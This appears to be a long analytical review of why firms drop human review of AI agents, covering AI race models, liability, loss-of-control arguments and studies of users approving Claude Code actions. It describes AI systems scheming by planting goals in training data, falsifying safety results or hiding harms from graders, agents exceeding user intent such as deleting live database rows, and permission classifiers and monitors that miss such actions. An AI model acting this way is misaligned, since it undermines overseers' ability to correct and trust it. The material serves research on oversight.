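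Outsiders also benefit from verification indirectly. Catalini and colleagues point out that a firm that checks its agents produces tools and knowledge about how agents fail, which other firms can use without paying, so each firm has a reason to let the others do the checking.

### When a rival drops the review

Competition can make a firm drop a review that it would prefer everyone to keep. Suppose two firms each decide whether to keep human review, with these payoffs (firm A's first):

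| | Firm B keeps review | Firm B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps review** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Firm A drops review** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps its review, A gets 4 by dropping its own and 3 by keeping it. If B drops its review, A gets 2 by dropping its own and 1 by keeping it. A does better by dropping its review in both cases, and the same is true for B. Both therefore drop their reviews and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had kept them.

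Suppose a firm that drops review faces a liability charge of 2. A firm that drops it alone now earns 2 instead of 4, less than the 3 it would earn by keeping it. If both drop it, each earns 0, and either could earn 1 by keeping it. Both firms therefore keep review, and neither pays the charge. Any charge above 1 would have this effect, provided the firms expect to pay it if they drop review. If a regulator catches only half of the firms that do, the expected charge is 1, and firms have no reason to prefer keeping review.

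Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, analyse a more extreme contest, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team gets a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works without causing a disaster. A human checkpoint would count as safety in this model if it slows the team down and makes a disaster less likely.

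A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival builds a working AI, the team gets 1 minus its enmity towards that rival, so at an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety.

The table shows the probability of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas, when enmity is 1 and capability varies between 0 and 2. A team can gain at most 1 point by giving up all its precautions, so both capability and risk-taking matter.

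| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More rivals usually make the race more dangerous. A team's own lack of safety matters only if it wins, so a team with more rivals, and therefore less chance of winning, has less to lose by taking risks. When teams know nothing about capabilities, the equilibrium level of safety is the range of capability divided by the product of the number of teams and their enmity, up to a maximum of 1. For the five teams in the table, that is 2/5, or 40%. Lowering enmity to 0.5 reduces the risk with five fully informed teams from 67% to 45%.

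As an exception, adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability. If capability varies between 0 and 10, the risk is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the winner is less likely to be weak with five teams than with two.

More surprisingly, Armstrong and colleagues find that the teams are safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. If every capability is public, the leader knows how far ahead it is. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and so accepts a 70% chance of disaster. With a lead of 1 or more, it takes full precautions.

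This finding partly depends on the assumption that the smallest lead guarantees victory. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* instead assumes that a lead only improves a team's chances. Publishing capabilities then makes teams compete harder if they learn they are close, and relax if they learn they are far apart. Public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when small leads are very likely to decide the race. Small leads are much less decisive in most software markets, since a firm can usually survive a rival releasing a feature a month earlier.

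Newer models also complicate the argument for secrecy. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises work by Fudenberg and Koh on two firms that choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of disaster. Hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to sustain a slower pace, presumably because neither can tell whether the other has kept to it. The newer work is closer to Armstrong and colleagues on the number of rivals. The same summary reports a model by Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors in which firms shift spending towards speed when a fixed pool of resources is split among more of them.

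People in at least one experiment behaved much as these models suggest. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, and that participants also responded to their opponent's last move. This supports the idea that competition changes how much risk people accept, though we can't infer from a simplified game how large the effect is in real companies.

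### Who could make firms pay for skipping verification

In practice, firms bear the losses from many of their own failures. If an agent deletes its owner's sales records, most of the loss stays inside the firm. *To regulate or not* (2019) models this as a race in which the risk falls on the player who skips safety. A firm that bears the risk has much less incentive to drop a worthwhile review. The incentive is strongest where the harm falls on outsiders, takes years to appear, or is hard to trace to its source. A firm can still misjudge a risk it bears. If the firm in the review example believed that reviewers caught flaws in only 0.5% of changes, it would drop the review even if it had to pay the full 10,000 dollars for each flaw.

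Customers can also punish a firm that skips its checks. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), competing teams share the market in proportion to their speed, but an unsafe team that is found out gets nothing. If skipping precautions doubles a team's speed, an undetected team wins two-thirds of the market against a careful rival instead of half. Ignoring the cost of precautions, skipping them lowers the team's expected share once the chance of being found out exceeds a quarter.

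The two-firm game also changes if customers will pay more for reviewed work. Suppose a firm earns 3 instead of 1 when it keeps review and its rival drops it, and the other payoffs stay the same. Each firm then does better to keep review if its rival drops it, but still does better to drop review if its rival keeps it. The market splits, with one firm selling reviewed work and the other unreviewed work. This may be a good outcome if the buyers of the unreviewed work know what they are getting and bear the consequences.

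Firms may stop verifying their work if buyers can't tell whether it has been verified. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) describes a market in which AI-generated attestations make fraudulent verification look authentic, so verified and unverified work sell at the same price. Suppose buyers would pay 120 dollars for verified work and 80 for unverified work, and half of the work on sale is verified. If they can't tell which half, they pay about 100. A seller who spends 30 dollars on verification gets the same price as one who spends nothing, and so has a reason to stop. As sellers stop, the price falls towards 80, even though verification is worth 40 dollars to buyers and costs only 30. A hard-to-fake record of who or what checked the work could prevent this.

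Courts and insurers can act even when customers can't see the difference. Catalini and colleagues favour mandatory insurance and strict liability, under which a firm pays for harm even if no one proves it was careless. In their model, either would make firms willing to spend more on verification. An insurer that covered the full 10,000 dollars per flaw could offer a firm a discount of up to 300 dollars a change for keeping the review, and the firm would spend 100 dollars to get it. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to start competing on how well they can guarantee an agent's results, and worry that this may favour a few firms with enough capital to cover large losses.

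To set such a price, insurers need standard incident reports, records of what agents did, and failures that don't all happen at once. If thousands of insured firms use the same model, one shared flaw could produce thousands of claims in a week. Liability also requires an identifiable person or firm to charge. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, considers software that keeps selling a service and collecting payments after any record of its owner has been lost. He proposes giving ownership to whoever first takes control of it, with a bounty if nobody would otherwise do so. The problem is harder between countries. Catalini and colleagues describe an arms race in which each state cuts safety to stay ahead of the other, and no court can reliably impose a charge on both.

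Little is known about how well these remedies would work. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, expect market forces to drive the design and deployment of agents, but say that how competition will shape them is an open question for economists. Fagan suggests that full automation without human oversight may eventually become efficient in certain domains, and gives the example of a newsletter that software compiles, sends out and charges for. Paying someone to approve every issue might well cost the publisher more than letting an occasional bad link through.

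Firms can also avoid much of the loss by reviewing selectively. Suppose a tenth of the changes in the review example are risky, and a reviewer would catch a flaw in 20% of those and about 1.1% of the rest, which keeps the overall rate at 3%. Reviewing a risky change saves the firm 400 dollars and costs 100, so the firm will do it even without a liability rule. Reviewing a routine change saves the firm only 22 dollars, so it won't. That review would have been worth 111 dollars to everyone combined, so skipping routine reviews wastes about 10 dollars per change, averaged over all changes, compared with 200 if the firm drops all reviews. *When Agents Act Unwatched* likewise recommends concentrating human attention on consequential actions that are hard to reverse, cases of high uncertainty, and actions that affect third parties. However, it is difficult to identify the risky changes before anyone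 has reviewed them.

A cheap automated check can make human review no longer worthwhile, even for society as a whole. Suppose the check costs one dollar per change and catches five-sixths of the flaws a reviewer would have caught. The flaws it misses cost the firm and everyone else a combined average of 50 dollars per change, so adding a 100-dollar human review would cost more than it saves. This reasoning holds only if the firm has measured how well the check catches its own agents' flaws.

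Total damage can still rise, because a firm tends to make more changes when they are faster and cheaper. A firm that made 100 changes with no check would let through three flaws of this kind. With the automated check, it could make 800 changes and let through four. The extra 700 changes may easily be worth one more flaw if every flaw costs about 10,000 dollars. But if a few flaws could do irreversible damage, the average cost per change is a poor guide to whether the firm should make the extra changes.

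## From a missing checkpoint to loss of control: the arguments and their objections

A firm that removes a human checkpoint can usually restore it. If agents approve corrections to the documentation that turn out badly, a manager can bring back the human reviewer the next morning. Loss of control is a far worse state, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems that matter to them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review by an international group of experts, uses the term similarly, for situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it.

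There are three arguments for how widespread closed loops could lead to loss of control. The first is about institutions that stop needing people, the second is about automated firms that depend mostly on each other, and the third is about AI systems that build their successors. They differ in how much they assume about the AI's aims.

### Institutions that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and co-authors, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well because they needed people. Voters and customers influence these systems deliberately, but people also influence them just by being necessary. A firm that needs workers and a state that needs taxpayers both have a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. The paper suggests that this influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

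Suppose a minister orders a benefits office to stop paying people entitled to the money. Clerks can object, delay, resign or call a newspaper, and the minister knows it. If agents assess the claims, check the assessments and stop the payments, the order could take effect that afternoon. An agent might refuse, but only if whoever built it had designed it to.

The argument has six premises:

1. Institutions serve people partly because people vote and buy things, and partly because institutions need people's work and judgement.
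2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in most of that work.
3. Competition leads institutions to hand over the decisions as well as the work, until no person decides at any step. (This premise needs closed loops.)
4. Institutions then have less reason to serve people, and people have less power to make them.
5. Losses in one area cause losses in others, because firms can use their economic power to shape laws and culture.
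6. People end up with too little influence to reverse the process.

The argument does not require AI systems to have hostile or hidden aims, rebel or conspire. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, largely agrees with it and stresses that it works even if every AI system understands and follows its instructions. It is enough that those who hand over more decisions outcompete those who hand over fewer, as in the race models.

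Automation would weaken people's position even if the checkpoints stayed, because a few hundred approvers can't strike as effectively as a million workers. But the approvers could still refuse to approve work, and removing the checkpoints removes the last people in the institution whose refusal would stop anything.

The premise that institutions serve people because they need them is open to doubt. Mowshowitz points out that authoritarian regimes have oppressed people whose work they needed. Institutions also seem able to serve people they don't need. Many states pay pensions to people who will never work again, presumably because pensioners vote and because younger people care about them or expect to grow old. Kulveit and co-authors could reply that those reasons depend on voters and workers still having some power. Being needed probably does make institutions serve people better, but nobody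 knows by how much.

### Automated firms that depend on each other

Firms competing to supply what people want could also lose track of what that is. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and those that are hard to measure. A police force can lower the number of reported crimes by preventing crime or by discouraging people from reporting it. An automated system that tries thousands of strategies and keeps those that lower the number may well find both. A verifier that checks only the number would approve both, so this is the problem of the wrong specification at the scale of a society.

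People can correct the measure when they notice the trouble. Christiano expects this to work for a while, until the systems become too complex for people to correct by reasoning and the corrections themselves come from automated trial and error. He thinks there may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, because people really will be getting richer for a time.

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes*, tells a story in which software that advises managers becomes good enough to replace them, and companies that don't adopt it fall behind. The automated companies trade with each other in materials, construction and utilities, faster than people can follow. Together they form what he calls a production web, which can operate with no input from companies outside it. Goods become very cheap, so it is hard to prove in court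 that the companies harm anyone. By the time people are sure that the companies are working against humanity's long-term interests, people depend on the companies too heavily to stop them. The companies eventually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

Critch tells the story in several versions. In one, the companies automate engineering before management. In another, the banks automate to keep up with the companies instead of losing their business. His main point is that the outcome is the same each time. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. Similarly, aligning or shutting down a single company would change little as long as the competitive pressure remained.

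Put together, Christiano's and Critch's accounts rest on these premises:

1. Firms direct AI systems at goals they can measure, such as output or profit, which match what people want only roughly.
2. Firms that let AI systems run things negotiate and produce faster than firms that wait for people, and take business from them.
3. Boards therefore let the systems decide and act without asking. (This premise needs closed loops.)
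4. The automated firms come to trade mainly with each other, while people depend on them for basic needs.
5. The firms' goals and people's interests drift further apart, and nobody can stop the firms without causing enormous harm.

For this to happen, the systems' goals have to differ from what people want, but they don't have to be hostile. Christiano also describes a worse possibility, in which training produces systems that seek influence for their own purposes. Training keeps whichever systems score well, and these systems would have a good reason to score well. He says he doesn't know how often training would produce them. If it does, tests for good behaviour may favour the ones that are best at seeming well behaved.

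Christiano has objected that Critch's story doesn't explain why a company whose AI was trying to serve its shareholders would stop benefiting them. Such a company might also automate everything and invest heavily, but it would still pay out the proceeds when the shareholders wanted them. If drinking water ran short, it would work as hard to secure water as it had to build factories. It would also warn its board about where things were heading.

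Critch answers that the board stops listening to its automated chief executive. They meet regularly at first, but the meetings slow the company down. The board then tells the chief executive to go ahead without meetings, even after it warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely. Every board would like the others to stop doing this, but the boards fail to reach an agreement.

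In Critch's version, then, the company goes wrong because its board no longer reviews any decisions. But a board could stop approving ordinary decisions and still meet once a year to discuss a few large questions, such as whether there will be enough drinking water, which would slow the company very little. Critch accepts that supporting people would cost companies little in the long run, but thinks that companies with no concern for people could win early, when the advantage matters most. The disagreement is therefore about how much occasionally listening to people would slow a company, and how much being slower would harm it.

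### AI systems that build their successors

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

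Whether progress would explode depends on how much each round of improvement speeds up the next, which Yudkowsky treats as a question about the returns from reinvesting intelligence. If the first generation takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of generations would fit into 24 months. If each generation instead takes 20% longer than the last, because the easy improvements come first, progress slows down. Research also has to wait for chips and experiments, so the endless series is an idealisation.

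Even without an intelligence explosion, shorter generations would give a company more reason to drop human review. A two-month review lengthens a 12-month generation by a sixth, but more than doubles the length of a six-week one.

Recent work concentrates on AI research inside the companies that build AI. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, point out that the most advanced systems will first operate inside the company that develops them. They expect automated research to help the leading company get further ahead. Outsiders may see little of this. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts internal use with public products, where visible problems often push a company to improve. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) summarises the fear that automated AI research could speed up so much that people can no longer understand or audit it.

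A flaw can pass from one model to its successor through ordinary steps. Suppose a model tends to overstate how certain its experimental results are. Engineers use it to write training examples for its successor, grade the successor's answers and write the safety tests. The successor learns the habit from the examples, the grading rewards it, and the tests don't check for it.

Suppose a check that people design independently of the model has an 80% chance of catching this flaw in each generation, while a check that the flawed model designs has a 20% chance. If the result in each generation doesn't depend on earlier results, the flaw has a 0.8% chance of surviving three of the human-designed checks and a 51% chance of surviving three of the model's own. Both figures would probably be higher in practice, because repeated checks of the same kind tend to miss the same things.

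The premises are:

1. AI systems become able to do most of the research that leads to better AI systems.
2. Companies use them for it, because a company that falls behind may not catch up.
3. A model produces the training data, code and tests for its successor, and no person who understands that work decides whether to use it. (This premise needs closed loops.)
4. Flaws in one generation carry over to the next and weaken the checks that would have revealed them.
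5. The company comes to rely on systems whose flaws nobody can find or remove.

The overconfident model has no hostile aims and does not hide its flaw, so a customer or a rival laboratory might well notice it. The danger is greater if the model hides aims of its own, which Stix and colleagues call scheming. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) warns that such a model could interfere with research by planting goals in the training data, falsifying the results of safety experiments, or failing to report harmful behaviour when grading other models. An unintended flaw seems more likely than scheming, but less likely to lead to loss of control.

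Clymer and colleagues call rapid self-improvement speculative and say it may never happen. But flaws can pass from one generation of AI systems to the next without it, even if the generations are a year apart. As a safeguard, Clymer and colleagues want developers to understand the important details of how their systems are trained and tested, even when agents do the work. They also say developers should not rely on AI to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust the AI.

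In 2024, scientists from several countries called for a rule that no AI system may improve itself without explicit human approval. Clymer and colleagues note that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. Approval from someone who can't follow the research would satisfy the rule, but the system would still be improving itself without an effective human check.

### Widespread, correlated and hard to reopen

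All three arguments need a further step, because one firm's closed loop does not mean society has lost control. If a bank's agents approve bad loans, the bank loses money, its customers go elsewhere and its managers can put people back in charge. Society loses control only if closed loops are widespread, fail together, and cost too much to reopen.

It matters how widespread the loops are, because if only some firms use them, people can turn to others that don't. It also matters whether the loops fail together, even if the average failure rate stays the same. Suppose 100 electricity companies let agents balance their grids, and each has a 1% chance of a serious failure in any month. If the failures are independent, an average of one company fails each month, and the chance that ten or more fail in the same month is less than one in ten million. If all the companies instead use one model that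 fails everywhere at once, the average is still one failure a month, but each month there is a 1% chance that all 100 fail together, leaving no neighbour to supply power or lend engineers.

Christiano expects an unrecoverable failure of this kind to begin during a crisis, such as a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack. A few automated systems would fail under the unusual conditions, making conditions more unusual for other systems and causing them to fail too. He adds that people who are good at fixing small failures may never see a medium-sized one that would warn them about the large one.

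A firm can easily put people back at a checkpoint the day after removing it, but this tends to get harder over time.

One reason is speed. If each agent keeps four reviewers busy, as in the earlier example, a firm that has replaced 50 programmers with 50 agents would need 200 people to review everything. If it has kept ten reviewers, they can check only 5% of the changes.

Another is lost skill. The missing junior loop would leave fewer people able to review. MIT summarises a related model in which people learn less when agents give them good answers. A community's shared knowledge comes from what individuals learn, so it shrinks too. In the model, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off overall, but very accurate AI leaves them worse off. The amount of knowledge the community retains also has a tipping point. An agent that is nearly always right can thus make a human checkpoint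 harder to reopen than a mediocre agent would, because people have less reason to stay in practice.

Dependence makes the loop even harder to slow down. Customers, suppliers and other automated systems adjust to its speed and price, so slowing it down hurts all of them. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano imagines an economy that has delegated its work to 100 billion AI workers. People would have no other way of getting the work done. An attempt to reverse the change would fail because almost everyone active in the economy would oppose it, and most of them would be AI workers able to stop it.

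A definition from Clymer and colleagues measures something similar. They count most of an AI laboratory's research as automated once giving up the agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. Such a laboratory could still restore human checkpoints, but it would need a very strong reason.

Restoring human checkpoints gets harder while an automated loop works well, and a firm usually doesn't learn that it should restore them until something goes wrong. The point of no return may therefore come long before the worst harm. Mowshowitz treats the two as separate events and thinks people would quite likely lose any realistic way back well before the consequences became fatal.

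### Measuring who decides

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), published by the research institute RAND, tries to make this kind of change measurable. Its model uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A decisive coalition is a group that can settle a question if its members agree. It is minimal if losing any one member would leave the group unable to settle the question.

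In a committee of three people who decide by majority, any two members form a minimal coalition. If an AI agent takes one seat, the two remaining people can still settle a question together, but either of them can also settle it with the agent. If agents take two seats, they can outvote the remaining person every time, even though the voting rule hasn't changed and a person still sits on the committee.

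Moon and Boudreaux propose to track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They say people can lose influence when they drop out of decisions, when AI systems join the deciding group, or when AI systems control which options the group sees. Suppose the committee still consists of three people, but an agent chooses the two suppliers they vote on from a list of 40. Although only people vote, the agent has made most of the decision by ruling out 38 suppliers. A checkpoint where a person picks one of an agent's suggestions can have the same weakness.

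In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition settles every question. A human dictator or a committee that decides everything unanimously would also fit this description, so whether AI is in charge depends on who belongs to the coalition and whether anyone can change its membership.

In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives practical reasons why people might be unable to leave such a state. The AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might lack the skills to use it, and removing the systems from every institution would be expensive and complicated. These reasons match the causes of reopening cost, and they are empirical claims the mathematics can't settle. Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision an AI system handles.

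### Why owners might keep control

AI systems belong to people and firms, who have good reason to switch off a system that no longer serves them. According to Mowshowitz, the economist Tyler Cowen's response to *Gradual Disempowerment* assumes that owners will control each AI system, and that any threat must come from AI systems coordinating with each other. This objection is serious because AI systems need electricity and computers that somebody can turn off. Shareholders can dismiss managers, and courts can seize a company's assets. If the systems belong to competing owners and don't cooperate, each could also check the others.

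Mowshowitz replies that many owners will choose to let their systems act on their own because it is more efficient. He also says the argument depends on people failing to coordinate, not on AI systems coordinating. In Christiano's account, ownership may also stop giving people real influence. Investors try to use their profits to affect the world, but their advisers manipulate them into falsely believing they have had an impact. Even an owner who isn't deceived can switch off only their own system, and may lose the business by doing so while rivals continue. A government could order every electricity company to switch off its agents, but would hesitate if that might cause blackouts. Owners' control is therefore a good answer while human checkpoints are easy to restore, but a much weaker one once they aren't.

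In the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that there will be plenty of time to learn from failures, because they expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Inventing a method, turning it into a useful product and getting organisations to adopt it are separate steps, and adoption can't go faster than organisations and laws change. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because their owners had to rearrange the buildings and the work. Adoption also tends to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. If that continues, people will see how closed loops fail in fairly harmless uses before anyone trusts them with a power grid.

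The objection that adoption will be slow is strongest against the argument about institutions and weakest against the one about AI research. A company that develops an AI system can use it the same day, without persuading a customer and often without asking a regulator. Its staff also know the technology better than anyone. Slow adoption elsewhere would help, but human checkpoints would still become harder to restore, because a profession can lose its skills over 20 years without any single year looking alarming.

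Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that firms have a commercial reason not to deploy agents they can't control, because such agents make expensive mistakes. They point to self-driving cars, where companies that took safety seriously have done better than less careful rivals. In their view, control doesn't require a person to approve every action. Engineers can also monitor a system, restrict its access, and build in fail-safes that stop it automatically. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of this sort of supervision.

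Critics are right that a closed loop with good controls around it can be safer than an open one with a tired approver. Markets also give owners a reason to want agents that follow instructions. But the argument about institutions starts from the premise that agents follow instructions. The concern is that the economy as a whole could lose its ability to manage without them, and no single firm earns much by preserving that ability. Each owner would pay the full cost of keeping spare human capacity but receive only part of the benefit, the same incentive that leads a firm to drop a worthwhile review.

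Governments could pay for that capacity or require it. Kulveit and co-authors suggest taxing income from AI and requiring human oversight of key decisions. Mowshowitz doubts the oversight would achieve much, because overseers who don't understand the decisions and know they may lose their jobs for slowing things down will approve whatever they see. That is a good reason to distrust a rule that requires only a human signature. It is a weaker objection to a rule that also gives overseers time, training and protection from dismissal, although such a rule would cost more and countries would still be tempted to undercut each other.

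The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experts as divided over how likely loss of control is. It concludes that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed to cause it, but were improving in relevant ones such as working autonomously. This is reassuring mainly about AI that resists correction. It has less bearing on gradual displacement, where people voluntarily stop making decisions and the AI doesn't need to be able to resist them.

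The difficulty of reopening a closed loop is easier to investigate than most of these premises. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making if they had to. A firm could run a drill in which people take over one of its closed loops for a day, and record how much work they get through, how many mistakes they make and who complains about the delay. Repeating the drill every year would show whether reopening the loop was getting harder.

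## Experiments on people who approve agents' actions

Restoring a human checkpoint helps only if the person notices when something is wrong. The programming agent Claude Code is a good test of this because, by default, it used to ask users for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares users' answers to these requests with the decisions of a classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks each action in the user's place.

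### One dangerous command

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%), and the classifier blocked it in 937 (89%).

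Anthropic also gives the number of cases in which only one of the two stopped the command. The rest of this table follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding these testers as a second check behind the classifier would have stopped only six more commands, raising the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. If the two had missed commands independently, about 100 would have passed both, but 110 did. So there is no sign that people compensate for the classifier's weaknesses, as a human verifier is supposed to. The evidence is thin, though, because six is a small number and Anthropic doesn't report how many different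 commands it used.

The testers also did worse later in a session. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, although people who click through quickly also reach their fiftieth request sooner, which could explain some of the drop. Even early in a session, though, testers approved about five in six of the dangerous commands, so fatigue can't be the main problem and shorter shifts alone would not have made them good reviewers.

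### What users do with permission requests

Records of ordinary use support the same conclusion. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, and an earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading the requests, because most are harmless. If 1% of requests deserved refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. The comparison with plans is more informative, because users reject 39% of those that Claude presents for approval. They seem to review more carefully when deciding the direction of the work, though they may reject a plan just because they prefer a different design.

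Many users have turned off at least some permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have used that setting or told the program not to ask again about shell commands. As of June 2026, nearly half of the command-line version's active users had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval. For 43%, the rule covered an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost any program, so in practice they had permitted nearly everything.

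*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) suggests why people do this. It examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, typically because the alternative was to answer hundreds of requests per session. In 31, some of them also among the 80, the request gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains, and the request shows almost nothing of what that is.

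*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, likewise recommends that tools make clear what an action would do and whether the user could undo it. It also warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. If a tool saves the user's choice, an approval given out of fatigue will also apply to later actions.

Anthropic also looked for actual harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that scored 7 or more out of 10 for severity, a level that includes deleting rows from a live database. The figure was 2.4% for sessions in auto mode, where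 the classifier decides.

### Limits of the comparison

The testers had little reason to care what happened because they were not guarding their own code, and it may be sensible to assume that a test environment is harmless. Developers protecting their employer's database would probably refuse more of the dangerous commands, so 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often they would notice one. The classifier would probably still do better on commands like these, because developers would have to refuse more than six times as many as the testers did to match it.

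Anthropic sells Claude Code, built the classifier, and published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. That doesn't make the results wrong. However, clearly dangerous commands are the easiest kind for a classifier to recognise, and the programmer Simon Willison points out that 11% of even those would still have gone through.

The company's earlier article reports that an older version of the classifier missed 17% of a harder set of cases, 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" may not mean that the agent can overwrite the history of the shared code. *Measuring the Permission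 Gate*, an independent test that used deliberately ambiguous instructions, found a miss rate well above the company's figure.

A catch rate also means little without a false-alarm rate, since a verifier that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. The older classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic's staff. The company gives no comparable figure for the testers.

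The harm figures have a different weakness in that they cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automated ones, harm found this way would affect 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all automated ones, and the advantage of auto mode would disappear. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. And if the model that graded the sessions tends to miss the same kinds of harm as the classifier, it will undercount the harms that the classifier let through, making auto mode look safer than it is.

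Finally, blocking dangerous commands is only a small part of what a reviewer can do. The classifier checks whether an action is harmful and whether the user authorised it. An agent could write a payroll program that miscalculates everyone's tax without proposing any command the classifier should block. So the study provides little evidence about people who review finished work, or about AI systems that approve whole code changes. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

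### Why people stop checking

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge observed that designers who think operators are unreliable automate as much as they can, then leave the operators with the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. Typically, the operators have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

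After about half an hour, even a highly motivated person can't keep watching for something that rarely happens. A plant therefore needs an automatic alarm, and someone has to notice if the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If the plant uses a computer because it decides faster and weighs more information than a person can, nobody can check its decisions in real time.

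Taking over is no easier. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots in both directions. Skills fade without use, so an expert who has only watched for a long time may perform like a beginner. The operator also has to know what the plant is doing at that moment. People who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who answers an alarm may have to act at once. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so the job takes more skill than normal. Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of her day were relying on former manual operators, whose skills the next generation would not have, a problem that came to be called the missing junior loop four decades later.

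Auto mode can put a user in much the same position. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions. The user may not have looked at the work for hours, and now has to judge the actions on which the agent and the classifier got stuck.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on how people monitor automatic systems and use their advice. Complacency, in which people monitor too little, arises when other tasks compete for their attention. A programmer who answers permission requests while trying to finish something else is in that situation. Automation bias leads people to follow a system's bad advice and to overlook problems it didn't point out. Both affect experts as well as novices. Simple practice doesn't cure complacency, and training or instructions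 don't prevent automation bias. This is a problem for any law that relies on making overseers aware of the bias.

Giving people back some of the work seems to help. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* treats it as well established that returning control to the operator from time to time can prevent complacency. Bainbridge had suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. For a software team, this could mean that reviewers write some changes themselves each week. The firm would lose some of the time that the agents save.

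### Whether overseeing makes people worse at it

Mitchell and colleagues take the older findings further, claiming that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising agents weakens the abilities it requires. Theirs is a position paper that draws on other people's research, so the claim is only as strong as those studies.

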